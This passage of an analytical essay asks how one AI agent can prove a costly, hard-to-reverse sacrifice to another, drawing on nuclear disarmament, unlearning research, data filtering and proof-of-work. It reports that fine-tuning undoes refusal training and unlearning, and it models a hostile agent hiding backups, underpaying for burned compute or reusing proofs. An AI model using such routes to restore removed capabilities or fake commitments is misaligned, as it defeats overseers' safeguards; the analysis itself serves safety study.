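The relevant cost is what A would have to spend to replace the tool, even if A wants credit for the $80,000 it already spent. A spent that money before anyone proposed a truce, and keeping the tool won't recover it.

The second build often takes far fewer resources, because A already knows that the design works and which approaches failed. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* makes the same argument about nuclear weapons, that a state that once built them from scratch could do it again far more easily now that everyone knows it is possible and many people understand the basics. Occasionally the second build is harder, as when A's tool relied on a flaw in B's software that B has since repaired, so the old design no longer works.

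B could get a rough figure by asking a competent programmer who has never seen the tool for a quote to build an equivalent. A knows at least as much about the tool as the programmer, so A can probably rebuild it for no more than the quote. A quote of $5,000 would show that the deletion is inadequate. A quote of $200,000 would be less informative, because A may still have its design notes or a cheaper way to reverse the deletion without rebuilding the tool.

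### What a delay is worth

In the example, the rebuild takes a day, so A loses little by waiting. If it took 30 days, with a 2% chance each day that B's guard goes back up, the probability that the guard is still down at the end would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A hostile A would lose about $22,700 of the attack's expected value by waiting, which would raise the total cost of rebuilding to about $24,700 and make hiring cheaper. If hiring weren't available, the rebuild would have to take 160 days before the loss from the delay plus the $2,000 exceeded $50,000.

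A truce with a fixed end date makes delay more valuable to B. Suppose the truce lasts two weeks, B restores its defenses afterwards, and A needs at least three weeks to recover the deleted capability. A hostile A then can't attack in time, however much it spends. The same deletion might be nearly worthless for a year-long truce. B also can't rely on the first deletion to renew the two-week truce, because A may have spent those two weeks rebuilding.

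B can also raise the cost of a route by watching it. Suppose B has an even chance of noticing the one-day rebuild in time to restore its guard. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.98, or 49%, so A expects to lose $25,500 of the attack's value. Adding the $2,000 A pays brings the cost of the rebuild to $27,500, up from $3,000. But A can still hire someone for $10,000, so watching for a rebuild raises R by only $7,000.

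### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Arms-control experts have worked on this problem for decades. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2000 that disarmament should be irreversible, but have never agreed on what that means. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) reports broad agreement among experts that truly irreversible disarmament is technically impossible. A state can always rebuild its weapons if it is willing to bear the political, economic and other costs.

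Experts have therefore come to treat irreversibility as a spectrum. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) proposed defining it as "the costs and difficulty of reversal", and Wilton Park (2023), a British policy forum, repeated that definition in its reading for a conference. In 2018, an international partnership on disarmament verification listed four criteria: the cost of rebuilding, its difficulty, the time it takes, and the chance that others will notice. In the rule for R, cost and difficulty go into p, while time and the chance of discovery go into w. Mayhew and colleagues say the aim is to make rearming too costly for a state to consider seriously, which is the requirement that R exceed the gain from an attack.

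Putting a number on that threshold is harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency can stop monitoring nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable", and its member states argued as early as 1964 that this should depend on economics as well as technology. But the agency never formally defined the term. In 1989, a group of its consultants tried to set technical criteria and couldn't settle what "uneconomic to recover" would mean. Waste from different kinds of fuel varied too much for a single rule. A and B may find it just as hard to agree on a price for rebuilding a piece of software.

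Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023), in *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, call one step more irreversible than another if undoing it takes more time and resources. Diluting highly enriched uranium, for example, is harder to undo than storing it under seal. They also distinguish a single step from a whole programme. Even sealed storage can contribute to a high degree of irreversibility if the state also dismantles its centrifuges and facilities for working uranium metal. To rearm, the state would have to undo several measures, and each reversal would give inspectors another chance to catch it early.

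The costs of the steps in a route add up, because A has to complete all of them. This is consistent with counting only the cheapest route, since A needs only one. If A deletes its design notes and test data along with the tool, rebuilding costs more. But a backup of the whole system restores all three at once, and a hired agent needs none of them.

This makes software harder to disarm than a nuclear programme, because every route to a bomb requires fissile material, which is scarce, physical and possible to guard. B should likewise look for an input that every attack on it would need. If disrupting B's bookings requires an access key that B issues, B can cancel the key, and then it matters much less whether A has a backup or can hire someone.

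New Paradigms Forum objects that cost, difficulty and delay are matters of degree, whereas "irreversible" means that something can't be undone. This is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect B's calculation, which requires only that R exceed the gain from an attack. It is still a good reason to be suspicious when A calls a deletion permanent.

### What an honest agent gives up

The deletion must also cost an honest A less than the $20,000 it gains from the truce. Suppose A also uses the disruption tool to test how its own booking system handles overload, and these tests are worth $12,000 over the truce. An honest A that deletes the tool is still $8,000 better off. If the tests were worth $25,000, it would refuse, and B would be wrong to infer that A was hostile.

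The loss can't exceed the price of a harmless substitute. If a testing service can do the same work for $4,000, the deletion costs an honest A only $4,000, however much it relied on the tests. B can sometimes reduce the loss further by letting A keep a version of the tool that works only on A's own system, as long as A can't easily convert it back.

Closing more routes to reversal may increase the loss. An honest A loses nothing more by destroying a backup, but a promise never to build or hire anything that could overload a booking system would also rule out ordinary testing. States face the same difficulty with missiles and aircraft. Mayhew and colleagues note that almost all the vehicles that can deliver nuclear weapons can also carry conventional ones, so it is hard to expect states to give them all up.

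Muti and colleagues point out that states with little confidence in one another's compliance have a reason to prefer reversible steps, because they could then rearm quickly if an adversary did. An honest A that fears an attack by B might keep a backup for the same reason. B therefore can't infer bad faith from a backup, but lowering its guard would be just as unsafe as if A were acting in bad faith.

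### Taking a capability out of a model

If A's model is good enough at programming to write a new disruption tool, deleting the old one only leaves A with the work of rebuilding it. A more thorough offer would be to remove the skill from the model itself. Developers have three main ways of trying to do this, some much easier to undo than others.

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Developers go further with *unlearning*, training a finished model until it does badly on a chosen subject while trying to preserve its other abilities. In *data filtering*, they leave material on the subject out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text.

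Anyone who holds the weights can try to reverse these measures by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work on safeguards that developers add after pretraining. They found that fine-tuning could consistently undo these safeguards within several hundred steps (updates to the weights), and sometimes within a few dozen. Refusal training therefore adds almost nothing to A's reversal cost if A controls its own weights. If A runs on a hosted model, it has no weights to fine-tune, but it may be able to switch to another provider.

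### What relearning costs after unlearning

Unlearning can look complete when it isn't. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. They then retrained the model on part of the material it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the rest. They had chosen the two parts to have little in common, so retraining shouldn't have helped much if the knowledge was gone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

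| Method | General knowledge | Cyberattack questions after unlearning | Cyberattack questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU, a standard method | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking, another existing method | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with an add-on called CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| The same, plus the new method of Xiao and colleagues | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

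After RMU, the model seemed to know hardly anything about the subject, but retraining brought back about 90% of what it had lost. RMU also lowered its general knowledge score by more than 12 points. An honest agent would have lost that general knowledge for a deletion that a hostile agent could reverse. With the most resistant combination, the model regained only 18% of its loss and kept nearly all its general knowledge. Most of that improvement came from the existing add-on. The new method alone hardly helped RMU, which still ended at 53.9% after retraining.

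Xiao and colleagues explain the fragility by looking at which parts of the model's internal activity unlearning changes. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the others. Standard unlearning mostly alters the directions with large variation. In a simplified mathematical analysis, they find that T steps of retraining undo roughly this share of the change along a given direction:

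1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same extent. Their method concentrates the unlearning in those slow directions, so reversing it takes longer.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose judging unlearning by that delay directly. They track a model's error on the forgotten material as it relearns, subtract the error of a model that has fully learned the material, and add up the difference over time:

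delay = ∫ [error(t) − error(fully trained)] dt

For example, a model whose error stays 0.5 above the fully trained level for 100 steps and then drops to it would score 50. If recovery took 1,000 steps, the model would score 500. This measure is much closer to what B needs than a test score taken just after the unlearning, but it depends on the evaluator's training procedure. A hostile agent would choose the fastest procedure it could find, so a long delay in one test doesn't guarantee a long delay in practice.

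Other results from 2026 also suggest that B shouldn't accept a low test score as proof of removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) found that forgotten content can return after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it, so an honest agent might undo its own sacrifice by accident during routine training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could change the models' internals in very different ways. It also cites a study in which knowledge came back after a single step of fine-tuning.

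Unlearning methods are improving, especially at preserving a model's other abilities. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, find the components of a model that contribute most to a dangerous capability and change only those. On Qwen3-8B, another small model, their method cut the average score on biological, chemical and cyberattack questions from 62.1% to 38.9%. The model kept 95.8% of its performance on other tests, compared with 87.4% under an older method that caused a similar amount of forgetting. Their method also consistently slowed recovery, but strong enough retraining still restored part of the capability. The model had lost only part of its knowledge before that retraining, since 38.9% is well above the score for guessing.

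All these experiments used fairly small models and measured answers to test questions, so they don't give a dollar price for restoring a working skill such as disrupting a booking system. They do show that retraining can often reverse a deletion, and that B can't learn the cost of retraining by asking the model questions.

### Leaving the material out

Filtering has produced more durable results. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats. A program flagged documents that contained listed terms, and in one version of the filter a small AI model then reviewed the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the review and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The review used less than 1% as much computing power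 as the training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models.

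Each of the fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. At an illustrative rental rate of $4 per processor-hour, the computing cost is $136. The experiment shows that $136 of computing power, spent in the ways the researchers tried, wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that $50,000 would fail. An attacker could also repeat the whole training run with the missing documents included, processing about 1,800 times as many tokens as the fine-tuning did. The true cost of retraining lies somewhere between $136 and the cost of that full run, but the experiment doesn't show where.

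Filtered models can also make up for missing knowledge without any training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. An agent that can search the web may therefore recover much of the missing knowledge, at least where the information is public. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers also tried training models on false information about the subject. They found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions it was meant to make them fail.

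Filtering training data also can't change a model that already exists, so the operator of an agent like A would have to replace the model with one that had never learned the material. The old weights would then be a backup. If they came from a public website, A could download them again even if the operator had destroyed its own copies.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a large developer in Beijing, tried something similar on a much bigger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion weights. It released the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but preserved its general coding skills. The company said it didn't want its open release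 to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Removing the specialized material left most of the skill, probably because finding and exploiting flaws draws heavily on the general programming ability that Moonshot wanted to keep. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training on top, so leaving material out of the new training couldn't remove what K3 had already learned.

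Moonshot wanted to limit misuse, not offer a truce, but its figures show how much the cost of reversal depends on who does it. Moonshot trained the stronger version too, and if it kept those weights, it can restore the missing ability by loading a file. People who download the released model would have to retrain it, and as Constantin notes, nobody can recall an open model after that.

An agent that runs on Kimi K3.1 Pro could switch to DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Without any retraining, this could recover about half of the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed, and it would cost little more than a download and a machine to run the model on.

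## Judging burned computing power and burned money

Deleting a tool is a weak sacrifice if A can restore, rebuild or hire what it deleted. Burning computing power or money avoids that problem, because a backup can't restore a used hour of processor time or a destroyed coin. To replace a burned $15,000, A has to earn another $15,000. But B still has to find out how much A really gave up, and whether a hostile A would have made the same sacrifice.

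### How proof of work works

An agent can show that it has used computing power by solving a puzzle called a proof of work. Most of these puzzles rely on a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a long, random-looking number. Computing the hash of a text takes an instant, but the only practical way to find a text with a particular kind of hash is to try one text after another.

1. *Challenge.* The judge sends A a short text and says how many zeros the hash must start with.
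2. *Search.* A adds a number to the end of the text and computes the hash. If the hash doesn't start with enough zeros, A tries another number.
3. *Check.* A sends back the number that worked, and the judge computes a single hash to confirm it.

In *Anubis*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2025) works through a real challenge. The solver had to find a number to add to the text 5d737f0600ff2dd so that the hash of the result started with four zeros. Each digit of the hash has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 tries on average. Ormandy's program found a number that worked, 47224, in 17 milliseconds. Each extra zero would multiply the average work by 16.

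A solver has a nearly 10% chance of finishing a puzzle with a tenth of the average work or less, so one solution is an imprecise measure of how much A computed. Gupta, Saia and Young (2017), in *Proof of Work Without All the Work*, ask for many easier solutions instead of one hard one. With 100 solutions, the total work is typically within about 10% of its average.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed such puzzles in 1992 to fight spam. The sender of an email would do a calculation to show that the message was worth receiving. One message would take a little of an ordinary sender's idle processor time, but a spammer sending millions would run out. Their scheme relied on a central authority with a secret key. Adam Back independently invented a similar system, Hashcash, in 1997. It needs no central authority, and its later version uses the search for zeros described above.

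### Unforgeable costliness

The computer scientist Nick Szabo called the property that makes such proofs valuable "unforgeable costliness". According to his blog post *Antiques, time, gold, and bit gold* (2008), people find or make objects that are very improbable or take a lot of effort to produce, and whose cost others can verify. They then use those objects to deal with people they don't trust. Gold is the usual example. *The Origins of Money* (Szabo, 2002) argues that shell necklaces served the same purpose for early humans, who made them even when close to starvation.

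The cost can collapse if someone finds a cheaper way to make the object. Wampum, strings of clam-shell beads, was legal tender in New England from 1637 to 1661. According to Szabo, European harvesting and manufacturing methods eventually inflated it a hundredfold.

Szabo's *Bit Gold* describes a digital currency made from proofs of work. Its main weakness, he wrote, is that the cost of a proof depends on the machine that produces it. Someone with a better machine might pay several orders of magnitude less than everyone else, and others might not notice at first. As a partial remedy, he proposed timestamping each proof so that buyers could estimate what it cost to produce at the time. That works for pricing a currency, but B needs to know what A paid, which may be far below the going rate.

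### What burning can prove about numbers

*Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) surveys the family of methods that includes proof of work. It defines resource burning as "verifiable consumption of resources solely to convey information". The resource can be processor time, storage space, a radio channel or human effort, as when a website asks visitors to decipher distorted letters. Proof of stake, which gives participants voting power according to how much of a cryptocurrency they hold, doesn't qualify because it measures a resource without consuming it.

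The main use of resource burning is to limit Sybil attacks by requiring a puzzle solution for every name at the same time, as in the tests that Douceur analyzed. If an attacker controls a fraction α of the computing power, honest participants can agree on a list that includes every honest participant. The attacker's share of the names on that list will be at most proportional to α, though the honest participants still won't know which names belong to the attacker.

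These defences can be very expensive. In May 2020, Bitcoin, which depends on proof of work, was using about as much electricity as Bangladesh. Researchers have therefore looked for schemes in which honest participants spend little unless someone attacks. If the attacker spends at rate T and honest participants join at rate J, honest participants in the 2017 scheme together spend at a rate at most proportional to T + J. Gupta, Saia and Young cut this to roughly √(TJ) + J in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*. When T is 10,000 and J is 1, the first formula gives 10,001 and the second gives 101, leaving aside constant factors.

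The newer scheme achieves this by making each name burn more to join when many arrive at once. The first name to join within a short window burns 1 unit, the second burns 2, and so on. If A's 20 copies all join in one window, they burn 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 units, while an honest newcomer who arrives at a quiet time burns 1. The scheme keeps the attacker's share of the names below a sixth, as long as the attacker has at most an eighteenth of the computing resources. In simulations, honest participants burned up to 100 times less than under earlier defences, and up to 1,000 times less when the researchers added machine learning to help spot fake names.

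Requiring participants to burn computing power or money for each name is a good way to make an attacker spend more than an honest participant, but only if the attack requires many names. A hostile A that wants a truce with B needs just one name, so it burns the same amount as an honest A.

### What burning can prove about intentions

A solved puzzle shows that somebody did some computing, but it doesn't directly show why. As with any sunk cost, B can only draw conclusions from how much A was willing to spend. In the truce, an honest A gains $20,000 and a hostile A gains $50,000, which gives the following results.

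| What the burn costs A | Honest A | Hostile A | What B can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $20,000 | Burns | Burns | A could be either kind |
| Between $20,000 and $50,000 | Refuses | Burns | A is probably hostile |
| More than $50,000 | Refuses | Refuses | Neither kind would do this |

A larger burn can be weaker evidence of honesty than a smaller one. If agent A burns $30,000 to get a truce with agent B, and that truce is worth $20,000 to an honest agent, B should ask how A expects to get its money back.

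Gupta and colleagues' survey illustrates this kind of reasoning with two friends choosing where to have lunch. Each gets −1 if they go to different places. If both go to the first friend's favourite, the first friend gets 10 and the second gets 1. If both go to the second friend's favourite, these payoffs are swapped. Suppose the first friend publicly burns 1 unit before they choose. Going to the second friend's favourite would now leave the first friend with 0, so the burn only makes sense for someone who intends to go to their own favourite. Similarly, a burn of $30,000 only makes sense for an A that intends to attack, unless B has underestimated what the truce is worth to an honest agent.

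Burning works better when a hostile agent has less to gain than an honest one. Suppose B keeps enough of its defenses in place during the truce that a hostile A would gain only $10,000 by attacking, while an honest A still gains $20,000 from the truce. A burn of between $10,000 and $20,000 then distinguishes the two, because only an honest A would still profit after paying for it. If the burn costs $15,000, an honest A comes out $5,000 ahead and a hostile A loses $5,000.

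### When the sender gets a discount

A has to actually pay the $15,000. B sees only the solution. B can use it to estimate the amount of computing and then look up the rental price, but a hostile A may have paid far less.

Suppose an honest A rents computing power at the market price, and a hostile A gets it for a fraction d of that price. A burn with a market price of P separates them only if

P < 20,000 and dP > 10,000.

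Both can be true only if d is more than ½. If a hostile A can get a discount of half or more, it can match any amount an honest A would be willing to burn.

A could easily get a discount that large. It might steal computing power, use machines that would otherwise stand idle, or have better hardware or faster code than B knows about. It might also profit from the results of the computation. Gupta and colleagues note that burning a resource doesn't have to waste it, since some puzzles involve useful scientific calculations and others have had people transcribe scanned books. This is fine if someone else gets the benefit, but if A can sell the results for $12,000, a $15,000 burn costs it only $3,000.

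### Spam and stolen machines

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a spammer's PC, electricity and connection cost at most a dollar a day in total, and that the spammer would want another dollar a day per machine for their labour. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message, and could probably charge that again if the puzzles made spam scarcer. At that price, 2,000 messages a day would bring in the two dollars, so each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to make spamming unattractive.

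The limit was 33 times the roughly 60 legitimate messages that the average computer sent each day. But spammers would buy fast machines, while ordinary people would use the ones they had. Even with the puzzles that least favored fast machines, which depended more on memory speed than processor speed, the slowest machines took four times as long as the fastest. Allowing for this difference reduced the margin to 8-fold.

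Hijacked computers shrink the margin further. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them and asked what it would take to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email. Each computer could then send at most 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take nearly six minutes, which left a margin of only 4.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with records from about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Depending on the limit, the puzzles would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending their usual daily email. Many people turn their computers on only shortly before they send messages, so they also checked hourly totals, and the share affected rose to between 5% and 13%. Honest senders would have to wait six minutes while their own computers solved a puzzle, whereas spammers would use other people's computers.

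Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for the first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that such schemes might change the numbers but added many complications, and that proof of work couldn't be a complete solution alone. A writer for CircleID reported that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines had made the email scheme unusable.

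B's position is easier in one respect, because A wants one truce, not 60 a day. B can therefore set a puzzle that takes weeks without inconveniencing people who send a lot of email. Stolen machines are still a problem. Gupta and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper that computing power costs money even when an attacker rents it from a network of hijacked computers, so d is above zero. But B would need it to be above ½.

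### Anubis and the AI scrapers

The same idea has come back as a defence against scrapers, programs that collect web pages to train AI models. Anubis, the software that produced the puzzle in Ormandy's example, makes visitors solve a puzzle before they can see a website. By default, the solution requires four zeros and gives the visitor access for a week.

Ormandy calculated what this would cost an AI company. He assumed that each of the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, represented one website using Anubis. A small virtual machine that Google provides for free can try about two million hashes per second, so in about six minutes it could solve enough puzzles to get a week's access to all of those sites. The computing bill wouldn't reach one cent a month until several million sites had installed Anubis. Meanwhile, people with slow devices complained about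 the wait.

The puzzles can still stop careless bots. A scraper that downloads pages without running the puzzle program won't get in, and its operator may not think the site is worth adapting it for. Ormandy got stuck because he wasn't using a desktop browser, and he had to write a short program to get past. But passing the puzzle only shows that someone has prepared, and they only have to prepare once. After one of A's copies has a working solver, the other 19 can use it.

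### Record computations on idle machines

In September 2026, two people broke the record for factoring an RSA number within 16 days of each other. An RSA number is the product of two large secret primes. Finding the primes takes an enormous amount of computing and checking them takes one multiplication, so factoring looks like a proof of work. The two records show how badly an observer could misjudge how much computing a result took.

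Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, on 3 September. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. Scientific American reported that Lu gave very few details of his method, apart from a remark about pencil and paper that may have been a joke. Anyone could confirm that the factors were right, but the factors didn't show how much computing power or money Lu had used to find them.

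On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of the AI model Claude and published the two primes (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the computation ran on idle GPUs, the processors that also run AI models. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software for GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

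Thirty GPU-years is about 263,000 GPU-hours, which would rent for just over $1 million at an illustrative $4 per hour. But if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, their owner paid for little more than electricity. If that came to 10 cents an hour per GPU, the computation cost about $26,000, or 2.5% of the market price. A hostile A with access to such machines could match the $15,000 burn for $375.

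The owner gets the discount only if it had no better use for the machines. If it could have rented them out for $4 an hour, burning an hour of computing costs it $4, whatever the electricity bill. To judge the cost, B would have to know how busy A's machines were and whether A could have found a customer for them.

Better methods can also make the same answer cheaper to find. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Google DeepMind published its results, but an agent that found a similar improvement could keep it private and still claim to have spent what the old method required.

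A can skip the computing entirely if it knows the answer in advance. Whoever creates an RSA number starts with two primes and multiplies them. If A chooses the number, it can do the same, wait ten days, and present the primes as the result of a million dollars' worth of computing. B should therefore always set the challenge itself.

### Tying the burn to one counterpart

Money benefits from reuse. Szabo explains that the cost of making a shell necklace, which at first looks like pure waste, is spread over every exchange the necklace makes possible. When A reuses a burn, the cost per counterpart falls in the same way, which destroys the burn's value as a signal.

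In the earlier case, an honest A gains $20,000 from a truce and a hostile A gains only $10,000. But a hostile A can show the same $15,000 burn to 20 counterparts and collect $200,000 by attacking them all.

To prevent this, B can write the challenge so that the solution is useless to anyone else. Hashcash includes the recipient's address and the date in the puzzle, and recipients can check that they haven't seen the solution before. If A changes one character of the address, the hash changes completely and A has to start again. Gupta and colleagues' 2017 scheme also includes the solver's public key, a long number that identifies the solver, so nobody can pass off another party's solution as their own.

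A can still do the work early if the puzzle includes a date, because it can put in a future one. B can prevent that by adding a random number it has only just chosen. B also has to reject any solution it has already accepted. Ormandy found that Anubis would let him exchange an old solution for a new pass the next day. The project's maintainer fixed the mistake within minutes of his report.

If all 20 counterparts set their own challenges, A has to do the work 20 times.

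| What A does | Cost to A | Profit of an honest A | Profit of a hostile A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns once for one counterpart | $15,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Burns once and shows 20 counterparts | $15,000 | $385,000 | $185,000 |
| Burns separately for each of 20 | $300,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Spends $20,000 on faster code, then burns separately at a tenth of the price | $50,000 | $350,000 | $150,000 |

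Separate challenges can't fix the problem in the last row. Faster code costs A the same whether it has one counterpart or 20, and every copy can run it. Spending $20,000 on faster code to avoid a $15,000 burn would be pointless with one counterpart, but with 20 it saves A $250,000. A price that makes sense for one truce may therefore be far too low for an agent that negotiates many.

### Why destroyed money is easier to price

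A can also burn money directly. On a public blockchain, it can send coins where the ledger's rules prevent anyone from ever spending them. Anyone can see how many coins A destroyed and look up what they were worth that day.

How A got the coins hardly matters. Even if A bought them years ago for a tenth of today's price, burning them means giving up what it could sell them for today. A could also keep the coins for later, but it can't store idle computing power, so it loses almost nothing by burning an hour that nobody would otherwise use.

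| | Destroyed money | Burned computing power |
|---|---|---|
| What B can check | The amount destroyed | A solution that usually takes a certain amount of work |
| What it cost A | Close to the public market price | Unknown, possibly a small fraction of the rental price |
| How A might pay less | Coins that are hard to sell, or that belong to someone else | Stolen or idle machines, faster code, secret shortcuts |
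| How to prevent reuse | Name B in the transaction | Name B in the challenge |

B still has to check which kind of coin A destroys. If A issued the coin itself, it can create a million of them, sell a few to an accomplice at a dollar each, and claim to have burned a million dollars. A widely traded coin avoids that problem, but stolen coins may be worth less to A than the market price if exchanges would refuse them. A very large holder also recovers part of the loss, because destroying some coins tends to make the others more valuable. If A owns 10% of the remaining supply and the currency's total value stays the same, A gets back about 10% of what it burned.

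A must also be unable to recover the coins afterwards. Sending them to an address with no known owner isn't enough, because A may secretly hold the key. B should also check whose coins they were, because if customers had entrusted them to A, the $15,000 loss fell on the customers and the burn may have cost A nothing.

A public price doesn't make burning work in the original truce, where a hostile A can still outbid an honest one. It helps in the reversed case, because B can set the cost between $10,000 and $20,000 with some confidence. If A can burn only computing power, B would have to value it at the lowest rate a hostile agent might plausibly pay. If that rate is 2.5% of the market price, B would have to require A to burn computing power with a market price of more than $400,000 to make a hostile A lose money. An honest A that rents its machines would pay at least 20 times what the truce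 is worth to it.

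## Deciding whether the cost is large enough

To decide whether a sacrifice is large enough, B needs to know more than its accurate market price. B also needs to know what the sacrifice is worth to a hostile A, which determines whether it deters an attack, and what B would lose by wrongly trusting A, which determines how much doubt B can accept.

The market price of what A gives up can be much lower or higher than the loss to a hostile A. Suppose every attack on B's bookings requires an access key that B issued, and A permanently returns its key. Nobody else would buy the key, so its market price is zero, but returning it costs a hostile A the $50,000 it could have made by attacking. Suppose instead that A deposits $60,000 with a third party, who will keep the money if B can prove that A attacked. If B has only an 80% chance of proving it, a hostile A expects to lose $48,000 by attacking,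 which is less than the $50,000 it would make. The deposit would have to be more than $62,500 to make the attack unprofitable.

A weighs the penalty against its own gain from an attack, not against B's loss. If an attack would earn A $50,000 and cost B $200,000, a $60,000 penalty is enough if A is certain to pay it, although it covers less than a third of B's loss. If the same attack would cost B only $30,000, a penalty equal to B's loss would be too small.

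### When B doesn't know what A could gain

Until now, B has known that a hostile A would gain $50,000 from an attack. Suppose B can only guess. It thinks there is a 20% chance that A is hostile. If so, B thinks A would gain $10,000 (70% probability), $50,000 (25%) or, since A might be working for a large competitor, $500,000 (5%). B would lose $200,000 in an attack and would save $8,000 by dropping its guard, so dropping it makes sense only if the probability of an attack is below 8,000/200,000, or 4%.

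That probability depends on what A would have to pay if it attacked.

| Cost to A of attacking | Who still attacks | Probability of an attack | B's expected loss | B's result after saving $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every hostile A | 20% | $40,000 | −$32,000 |
| $20,000 | A hostile A that gains $50,000 or $500,000 | 6% | $12,000 | −$4,000 |
| $60,000 | A hostile A that gains $500,000 | 1% | $2,000 | +$6,000 |

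Only the $60,000 cost is enough. A cost of $20,000 would stop 70% of hostile agents, but B would still do better to keep protecting itself.

The expected loss falls in steps, because a cost deters an attacker only if it exceeds what that attacker would gain. Raising the cost from $20,000 to $49,000 would achieve nothing. B would also be wrong to base the cost on a hostile A's average gain of $44,500, because a cost of $45,000 leaves the probability of an attack at 6%.

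Deterring the last 1% as well would take a deposit of more than $500,000. That would save B at most another $2,000, and it might drive away an honest A. If the truce lasts a year and tying up money costs 5%, a $500,000 deposit costs an honest A $25,000, which is more than the $20,000 the truce is worth to it. A $60,000 deposit would cost it $3,000.

All these probabilities are guesses, so B should check how wrong they could be before its decision would change. With the $60,000 cost, B would still be right to drop its guard if an attack were almost four times as likely, whether because A was almost 80% likely to be hostile or because almost 20% of hostile agents, instead of 5%, stood to gain $500,000. B is unlikely to mistake an 80% chance of hostility for 20%, but it could easily underestimate how common rare, highly motivated attackers are, since it may never have met one. It should probably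 spend more effort working out how much anyone could gain by attacking than assessing A's sincerity.

The answer also depends on what B has to lose, so two counterparts with the same beliefs about A can reasonably disagree about the same offer. If B kept good backups of its bookings and an attack would cost it only $30,000, its expected loss would be $6,000, and it could drop its guard without any sacrifice from A. If an attack would cost B $2 million, the remaining 1% risk would mean an expected loss of $20,000, and even the $60,000 cost to A wouldn't be enough.

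The costs in the table fall on A only if it attacks. Burning money works less well, because A pays it whether or not it attacks. A burn of $15,000 deters a hostile A that would gain $10,000, but one that would gain more than $15,000 still pays, and so does an honest A. Among the agents that burn the money, 6 in every 86 are hostile, or about 7%, which is above B's limit of 4%. A bigger burn doesn't help, because an honest A drops out at $20,000.

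### What a six-week delay amounts to

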